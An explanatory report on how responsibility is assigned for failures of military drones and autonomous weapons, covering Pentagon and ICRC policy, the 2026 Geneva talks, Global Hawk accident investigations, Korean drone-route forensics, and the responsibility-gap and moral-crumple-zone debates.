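These details may be out of date, because on 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, ordering the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September). *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, adds that the Pentagon must then review the directive every year, which would be its first fixed review schedule since the original 2012 policy.

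Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the pace in a letter to the defence secretary. Gallego (2026) cited the memorandum's aim of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and warned that weaker reviews could lead to attacks on civilians or friendly forces. He added that an adversary might manipulate a hastily introduced weapon to harm people in an allied country, which could then close its bases or airspace to American forces. But annual reviews could also make the policy safer by letting officials respond to failures that nobody foresaw in 2023.

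### Limits on targets, time and area

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) wants a treaty with specific limits instead of a general standard of judgement. It would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. It would also ban autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly, because software cannot reliably tell a soldier raising a rifle from one raising their hands to surrender.

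The ICRC's proposed treaty would restrict all other autonomous weapons. They could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, and only where no civilians are present. The treaty would also limit how long they operate, over what area and on what scale. A person would have to supervise them and be able to intervene and switch them off in time.

A planner can write most of these limits into a mission file, including a list of target types, a geofence, a latest time of attack and a maximum number of strikes. Supervision requires a link during the flight, so an area search without one would fail the ICRC's test even if the other limits were strict. Someone also has to check that no civilians are present, because the file cannot establish that.

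The ICRC argues that the limits it proposes for autonomous weapons are close to existing practice. Armed forces mostly use these weapons against missiles, radars and similar military objects, usually with a supervisor who can intervene. Critics can reply that a ban based on today's practice would stop forces from using better software later. Some military lawyers also think Article 57 requires a particular analysis but does not require a human to perform it, and they expect machines to do it as well as people one day. The ICRC answers that the law binds human beings, who remain accountable for the result. People may not always make the better assessment, but because they are accountable, a force cannot defend an unlawful strike by saying that the software approved it.

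### Control spread over the targeting process

Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar, thinks debates about autonomous weapons focus too much on the last moment before a strike. Ekelhof's *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) examines how armed forces choose and attack targets. Commanders set objectives, analysts develop targets, lawyers and other specialists review them, planners match them with weapons, and crews carry out the mission. A fighter pilot may drop a satellite-guided bomb through cloud on coordinates that others supplied, without seeing the target. Someone who looks only at the cockpit would see very little human control and miss the control that many people exercised earlier.

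Her account fits a UAV coordinate strike almost exactly. It also explains why replacing the pilot with an autopilot may change less than people expect if the same analysts and planners still choose the target.

Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*, however, argues that input during earlier phases cannot substitute for control while the weapon is in use, and that the user needs to understand both the weapon and its surroundings. This requirement may add little when the target is fixed and nobody expects it to change, but it is hard to avoid in an area search. There, none of the people in Ekelhof's process chooses the specific vehicle to attack, and spreading control over more of them does not change that.

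Spreading control across several groups can also weaken it, because each may assume that another has checked a value, as can happen with an ordinary RQ-4 mission plan. In the Belgrade case, several organisations handled the target and none of them caught the error. Ekelhof's argument is a good guide to where people exercise control, but a force that relies on it needs a record of who checked what. Otherwise, responsibility will be spread across all the groups involved.

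### The Geneva decision of November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. In early September 2026, a group of experts finished three years of work. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP report, says 128 countries agreed on a text defining these weapons. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) called the final report "significantly watered down", but noted a record number of states supported negotiating binding rules.

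The treaty's members met again in November and agreed on the 21st to start developing international rules, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to draft a text, and the members left open whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to opposition from those two countries.

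Some observers saw this as progress and others as failure. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, stressed that diplomats could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. Both views are fair because the experts now have a drafting task and a deadline, but a government that dislikes the result may still be able to treat it as advice.

If the new rules cover only weapons that select their own targets, as the ICRC's definition does, they will apply to area searches but not to coordinate strikes. The existing law of state responsibility would still govern a UAV that follows fixed waypoints across the wrong border, and the mission's planners would still have to follow Article 57 whenever the mission was an attack.

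## Tracing an accident back to the people who made the decisions

Before anyone can apply the law to a crash or a stray flight, someone has to establish who decided what. The operator is easy to find, because the unit knows who was on duty. A planner who left an airfield out of the mission file weeks earlier is harder to find, and may have contributed more to the loss. To avoid stopping at the operator, an investigator can start with what the aircraft did and ask five questions:

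1. Which instruction produced this conduct?
2. Who set the instruction?
3. What could that person have known at the time?
4. Who approved it?
5. Who could still have changed it?

The instruction may be a stored waypoint, a default setting, a command sent during the flight, or an entry that somebody left out. The third question covers only what people could have learned before the accident, because almost any mistake looks obvious afterwards. The fifth covers only people who had the authority, information and time to change the instruction. An operator with a working override but no sign that anything was wrong lacked the necessary information.

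### Three Global Hawk accidents

The table applies these questions to the taxi accident at Edwards, the loss off Spain and the crash at Grand Forks.

| | Edwards, 1999 | Off Spain, 2018 | Grand Forks, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | A stored taxi speed of 155 knots | Waypoints for only one divert airfield | An altitude override that left the go-around route in place |
| Who set it | Planning software, in a file that planners prepared | The unit's planners | The second pilot |
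| What they could have known | The speed, if they had validated the taxi commands for that contingency | That there were nearer airfields and gaps in the cover | The excess height, but the rule against a second go-around only from training or a better display |
| Who approved it | The contractor led test planning, and an Air Force programme office was responsible for contingency planning | The unit, which approved the mission plan | Nobody had to, but an instructor was present |
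| Who could still have changed it | The crew, if they had seen the speed before ordering the taxi | Planners and approvers before take-off; afterwards the pilot could only try for Rota or ditch | The second pilot and the instructor |
| What investigators named | A software fault, with overwork and slow planning as contributing factors | A cracked oil line, too few divert airfields, and overconfidence | The second pilot and the instructor, with the first pilot and a workstation lockup as contributing factors |

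For the 1999 accident, the answers largely match the official findings, which blamed a fault and a process rather than a person. The main addition is the division of duties described in *Innovative Development*. The contractor, Ryan, planned and ran the tests, while the Air Force programme office remained responsible for contingency planning and accident investigation. The office was therefore responsible for investigating failures in the kind of plan it oversaw, including the one that failed in 1999. The flight test centre was responsible for range safety, but before the accident it had raised no concerns serious enough to change this arrangement.

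The loss in 2018 had two necessary causes. The oil line failed, and the planners had left out airfields where the pilot might have landed safely after the engine failed. Assigning 60% of the blame to the oil line and 40% to the planners makes little sense, because removing either cause could have saved the aircraft. An air force can still ask which cause it could have prevented more cheaply, and adding an airfield to a file costs much less than redesigning an engine.

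The board attributed the 2021 crash only to individuals. It had some reason to, because the second pilot sent the wrong command minutes before the aircraft hit the ground. But according to Air Combat Command's summary, neither the pilot nor the instructor knew the stored go-around logic, and the summary does not list their training among the causes. Using the five questions, an investigator can trace the accident back from the pilot to whoever decided what pilots needed to learn about that logic.

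Being named as a cause is different from being held liable. According to CHIRP, the board needed only a "preponderance of the evidence", meaning that its conclusions were more likely true than not. Under US law, a military accident investigator's opinion about the cause cannot be used as evidence in a civil or criminal case arising from the accident. Commanders can still discipline the people involved, and the findings can damage a pilot's reputation.

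Sometimes an accident is traced back to people outside the organisation flying the aircraft. On 29 March 1999, staff at Nellis Air Force Base tested a radio code that tells an aircraft to end its flight. They did not know that a Global Hawk was flying over China Lake, in the neighbouring test range. The aircraft was high enough to receive the signal and crashed, as it was designed to do on receiving the code. The loss was about $45 million.

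The instruction came from outside the flight crew, and nobody could make the aircraft disregard it. *Innovative Development* attributes the loss to poor coordination of radio frequencies between the two ranges. The person who normally handled that coordination at Edwards was on leave that day, and people in the programme disagreed about whether the contractor had given proper notice. On the fifth question, nobody could have changed the instruction once it was sent, so the important decisions were all about who had to tell whom beforehand.

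### Files, logs and conversations

Investigators need several kinds of records to answer the five questions. The stored mission file shows what the aircraft would have done without further commands, as long as investigators have the version that was on board. The command log shows what people changed during the flight. Telemetry, the stream of measurements the aircraft sends to the ground, shows what it did. Voice recordings and chat messages are usually the best evidence of what people believed and intended.

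At Grand Forks, investigators could see from a mission file that the second go-around was missing, from a command log that the altitude had been overridden, and from telemetry that the aircraft had an extra 4,000 feet. They could not establish from these records that the pilots did not know about the go-around logic. They would need recordings of what the pilots said at the time, or interviews afterwards. Interviews are weaker evidence because people forget and may want to protect themselves.

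Even a precise log can leave the cause uncertain. At Grand Forks, the logged time of the workstation lockup matched the time of the first pilot's status requests, but Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the board did not definitively identify what caused the lockup. Events that happen at the same time may share a cause or be unrelated. If the records come from two computers whose clocks differ by 30 seconds, investigators may not even know which event came first.

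Telemetry also stops when the link is lost. After the Global Hawk crash in Afghanistan in 2011, investigators had no telemetry from the end of the flight and found no clear cause. Wreckage can provide some of the missing evidence. Searchers spent more than a month recovering parts of the 2018 aircraft from an 11-nautical-mile stretch of sea, and the board concluded that the oil line had failed from repeated stress.

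### Routes recovered from downed UAVs

A UAV that crashes abroad may still contain its route. Three small UAVs that came down in South Korea in 2013 and 2014 had flown stored routes with cameras on board. South Korean and American experts recovered the GPS coordinates, according to The Korea Times' *Three drones were sent from N. Korea* (2014). All three had taken off in North Korea and were programmed to return to their launch points. The one found at Paju, near the border, had taken off five kilometres north-west of the North Korean city of Kaesong.

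The return instruction is useful evidence because a sender who wants the photographs will normally bring the aircraft back. Photographs from two of the aircraft also matched the stored routes, so someone forging the coordinates would have had to forge the pictures too. The third aircraft's photographs were gone. According to 38 North's *North Korea Drones On* (2014), a local resident had found the wreck months earlier, thrown away the camera and used its memory card for personal photos.

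A route can also show what the planner wanted. One aircraft flew back and forth near a South Korean island, moving farther north with each pass, as it would to photograph an area strip by strip. However, the route does not show which officer ordered the survey.

Ten years later, the two countries had swapped roles, and in October 2024 North Korea accused South Korea of sending UAVs to drop leaflets on Pyongyang. *North claims analysis of drone proves departure from South's Baengnyeong Island* (Seo, 2024) describes North Korea's published analysis of 238 flight logs from a wreck. The last log recorded a take-off from a South Korean island at 11:25 p.m. on 8 October, for a planned round trip of 430 kilometres.

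South Korean analysts were doubtful. They objected that the logs began in June 2023, before South Korea had set up its drone command, and that the aircraft could fly for only four hours at up to 140 kilometres per hour. Neither objection is conclusive. Another unit or the manufacturer could have flown the aircraft before the command existed. At top speed, the trip would take

430 ÷ 140 = 3.1 hours

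so the range objection depends on how much the leaflets and a slower cruising speed would reduce the distance.

*From Pyongyang drone flights to Marine's death* (Lee, 2025) reports that South Korean investigators later found their own evidence and dated the loss of a South Korean UAV in Pyongyang to 9 October. That fits the North Korean log. Half of the round trip is 215 kilometres, which takes about an hour and a half at top speed, so the aircraft would have reached Pyongyang shortly before 1 a.m. on the 9th. The two hostile governments had little reason to coordinate these dates, so the match is much stronger evidence than either account alone.

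### Who gave the order, and who changed the records

The North Korean logs could show where the aircraft took off, but not who had ordered the flight or why. South Korean prosecutors questioned military officials and searched phones to find out. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Yoon, ex-military officials indicted for allegedly provoking North to justify martial law* quotes a note from the phone of the military counterintelligence chief: "We must create instability or seize the opportunity when it arises."

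A trial court convicted former President Yoon Suk Yeol in June 2026. On 4 December, an appeals court reduced his prison term from 30 years to 23, but found that he had approved the operation to create conditions for declaring martial law (The Korea Times, *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges*, 2026). After the first verdict, his lawyers had argued that the flights were a response to North Korean balloons carrying rubbish (ABC News, *Ousted South Korean President Yoon given prison term for drone flights*, 2026), and the same route would fit either motive.

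The unit's records were less reliable than the wreck. A training document recorded that UAVs No. 74 and No. 75 had both flown on 15 October 2024. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Court*, only No. 75 had flown, and people in the unit testified that a superior had told them to report No. 74 as lost on a normal flight. Investigators suspected that this was meant to hide the crash in Pyongyang six days earlier. The drone commander blamed "administrative shortcomings" and said that nobody could document a classified operation accurately.

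An investigator who had only that document would have looked for a fault in an aircraft that never took off. One protection is to calculate a checksum, a short number derived from the whole file, and store it with another organisation before the flight. If anyone changes the file later, its checksum will no longer match the stored one, but this check won't reveal an entry that was false from the start.

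Route data can correctly show which country a UAV came from and still lead investigators to blame the wrong people. In January 2026, North Korea again criticised South Korea after examining wreckage, flight logs and video from UAVs that had crossed the border. This time, three civilians had sent them. The Korea Times' *3 civilians get suspended prison terms for flying drones into N. Korea* (2026) reports that they had made four such flights, two of which crashed. A Seoul court gave them suspended sentences for breaking aviation safety law.

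Prosecutors also accused the three of helping the enemy, because North Korea could have read flight paths from memory cards in the wrecks. The court acquitted them of this charge, partly because nobody had proved that the aircraft carried such cards. North Korea had the wrecks, so the court in Seoul could not inspect them. Whoever holds a crashed UAV can choose which files to publish, and others can only check those files against evidence from elsewhere.

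Investigators can sometimes learn about a route without any stored data. The Houthi movement in Yemen claimed responsibility for the September 2019 attack on Saudi oil facilities at Abqaiq and Khurais, but a United Nations panel of experts on Yemen concluded that the Houthis had not launched it. The weapons probably lacked the range to come from Houthi territory, and they had approached from the north instead of the south. This reasoning ruled out one launch area but did not establish who had given the order.

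### The responsibility gap

So far, the five questions have led to people, even when investigators could not identify all of them. Some philosophers argue that with certain machines the search will end without finding anyone who deserves the blame. Andreas Matthias made this argument about machines that learn in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). It goes roughly as follows:

1. We can fairly hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they can control it and know enough to predict its behaviour.
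2. With an ordinary machine, someone usually meets this condition. The manufacturer answers for a machine that fails in normal use, and the operator answers for using it wrongly.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules while it works, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can fully predict or control what it will do.
4. For some of its actions, therefore, nobody can fairly be held responsible.

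Robert Sparrow applies a similar argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He starts from the principle that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He then asks who could be held responsible when an autonomous weapon kills people unlawfully. The programmers cannot foresee every choice the weapon will make, and may have warned that it could choose wrongly. The commander sent the weapon but did not choose its target. Punishing the machine would be meaningless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concludes that if none of them can fairly be blamed, it is wrong to use the weapon.

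Neither argument applies to an aircraft that executes a written plan. The 155-knot taxi speed surprised the crew at Edwards, but the number was in the file before take-off and anyone with access could have read it. The third step of Matthias's argument fails here because the aircraft's rules did not change. It may still be hard in practice to divide responsibility among dozens of people who each did a little, but Matthias and Sparrow describe a different problem, in which there is no one to hold responsible.

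The go-around logic at Grand Forks is a harder case because the aircraft behaved in a way its pilots did not foresee. But the people who wrote the logic could have foreseen it and told the pilots. A crew's lack of knowledge does not create a responsibility gap if someone else knew and had a duty to tell them.

Plans from language models fall in between. Nobody can predict exactly what plan a model will write, but a person can read the finished plan and refuse it. Whoever approves it then becomes responsible, provided they have time to understand it. If the model sends commands one at a time, there is no plan to read, and Matthias's argument becomes much stronger. It is stronger still for a group of attack UAVs that learns during the flight or chooses targets its planners never listed.

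Someone who could not predict what a UAV would do still has a poor defence if they knew how often it went wrong. A zookeeper who releases a tiger in a town cannot predict whom it will bite, but is responsible for the bite. Similarly, a commander who knows that one flight in 20 kills civilians by mistake chooses that risk for everyone below the route. Sparrow's claim that it would be unfair to blame the commander seems weakest in such cases. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), argue that the central question is whether people distribute the risk fairly, and want public regulation of how such weapons are designed.

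This answer depends on someone knowing the error rate. If a new weapon has flown only a few tests, the commander may know that it can fail but not how often. The commander may still be to blame for sending a poorly tested weapon, but that is a different fault from choosing to kill the people it hit.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish was concerned about the opposite mistake. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that the human operator of an automated system can end up taking the blame for its failure, even if they had very little control over what happened. This protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009.

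A responsibility gap, where nobody can be blamed for an accident, can lead to a moral crumple zone, where the blame falls on someone convenient. If an organisation cannot explain why its software behaved as it did, the operator who failed to stop it may be the only person whose mistake is easy to describe.

Grand Forks partly fits Elish's account. The pilots took over late and faced unfamiliar logic, but missing an error of 4,000 feet was a real mistake. The board also took the equipment into account, naming the workstation lockup. The 1999 and 2018 investigations fit poorly because neither put the main blame on the operator. For the Pyongyang flights, prosecutors went up the chain of command and decided not to charge any junior officers.

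Safety investigators use the substitution test to tell a personal failure from a badly designed job. They ask whether other people with the same training, information and time would have done the same thing. A unit could put ten crews in a simulator, give them the Grand Forks situation and count how many overshoot the runway. If only one does, the original crew may have performed badly, but if eight do, replacing the crew will not prevent the next crash. The crews must not know about the accident beforehand, which is difficult to ensure in a small community of pilots.

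### How people divide the blame

Experiments give some support to Elish's concern, although most are about cars. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people about imaginary crashes that killed a pedestrian. In each crash, two drivers shared control of the car, and either could be a person or a machine. The main driver decided first, and the second could intervene.

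When only one driver made a mistake, participants put more blame on that driver, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine shared the driving and both made mistakes, because the main driver failed to avoid the pedestrian and the second failed to step in, participants blamed the machine less. Under management by exception, an accident often involves a similar pair of mistakes, in which the automation takes a bad action and the operator fails to veto it. The experiment suggests that people will pay too little attention to the automation's mistake.

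In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (2022), Niek Beckers and colleagues asked participants to divide responsibility for a crash among the driver, the vehicle and its manufacturer. Participants recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash, but still blamed mainly the driver. That is unfair by the standard of the fifth question, because a driver without enough time to react could not have changed the outcome.

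In *Who Should I Blame?* (2006), Taemie Kim and Pamela Hinds had participants work with a robot in a laboratory. When the robot was more autonomous, participants gave it more of the credit and blame, and gave less to themselves and each other. When the robot explained its behaviour, they blamed other people less, but did not blame the robot less. An explanation on the ground station's screen might similarly protect an operator from unfair blame, although the robot in the study was very different from a UAV.

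*AI in the Sky* (Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, 2019) is the closest experiment to UAV operations. In three surveys, participants read about a human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or another AI system deciding whether to launch a missile strike on a terrorist compound, at the risk of killing a child. About 72% of those who read about the AI system were comfortable judging it morally, compared with 51% of those who read about the drone. Among participants who were comfortable making a moral judgment, more than 80% thought the strike should go ahead, regardless of who or what was deciding.

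However, participants blamed humans and machines differently. They were more lenient towards a human pilot who launched the strike than one who cancelled it, apparently because they saw the pilot as part of a chain of command that supported the strike. They did not make the same allowance for the machines. A superior's approval can therefore reduce the blame people place on an operator, which is reasonable if the superior knew what was happening but not if they signed without reading.

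Apart from Kim and Hinds's laboratory experiment, these studies measure the opinions of people reading short stories. An accident board has logs, interviews and months to consider them, so it may be less quick to blame the nearest person. The stories also let participants blame a driver, a pilot, a machine or in some cases a manufacturer, but not the people who matter most in mission-level control, such as the planner who wrote the route weeks earlier or the officer who approved it. An experiment that included those two people would better test how the public would judge a Global Hawk accident.

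### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven propose two conditions for designers to apply before anything goes wrong. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use to understand what it can do and that they may have to answer for it.

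Neither condition requires anyone to hold the controls. If a planner sets a geofence around a farmhouse to protect the family inside, a quadcopter that turns away at the geofence is tracking the planner's reason, even if its operator is looking elsewhere. If the family moves to a barn outside the geofence, the quadcopter stops tracking that reason, although it still follows every instruction in the file.

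These conditions failed in different ways in the three accidents. At Edwards, the crew wanted the aircraft to leave the runway safely, but the stored speed made it do the opposite, so tracking failed. Off Spain, the pilot had good reason to use a nearer airfield, but the aircraft could not divert there without waypoints. The people who had accepted gaps in the cover probably understood the danger, so the tracing condition may have held even though the aircraft was lost.

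At Grand Forks, tracing failed in the ground station because the pilots, who could act during the flight, did not understand the go-around logic. The people who wrote it understood it but could not intervene. For a UAV in flight, the tracing condition should apply to someone who can still send a command. The condition requires only one person with the right understanding, anywhere in the system, so someone could argue that the people who wrote the logic met it, but that reading would make it too easy to satisfy.

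The two conditions can also be met to different degrees, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't specify what degree is enough. A unit that wants to use the tracing condition therefore needs its own test. Before a flight, an instructor could choose a few points along the route and ask the operator what the aircraft will do if the link fails there, if the engine stops, and if it has to abandon a second landing attempt. An operator who cannot answer needs either more time with the mission file or a different mission.
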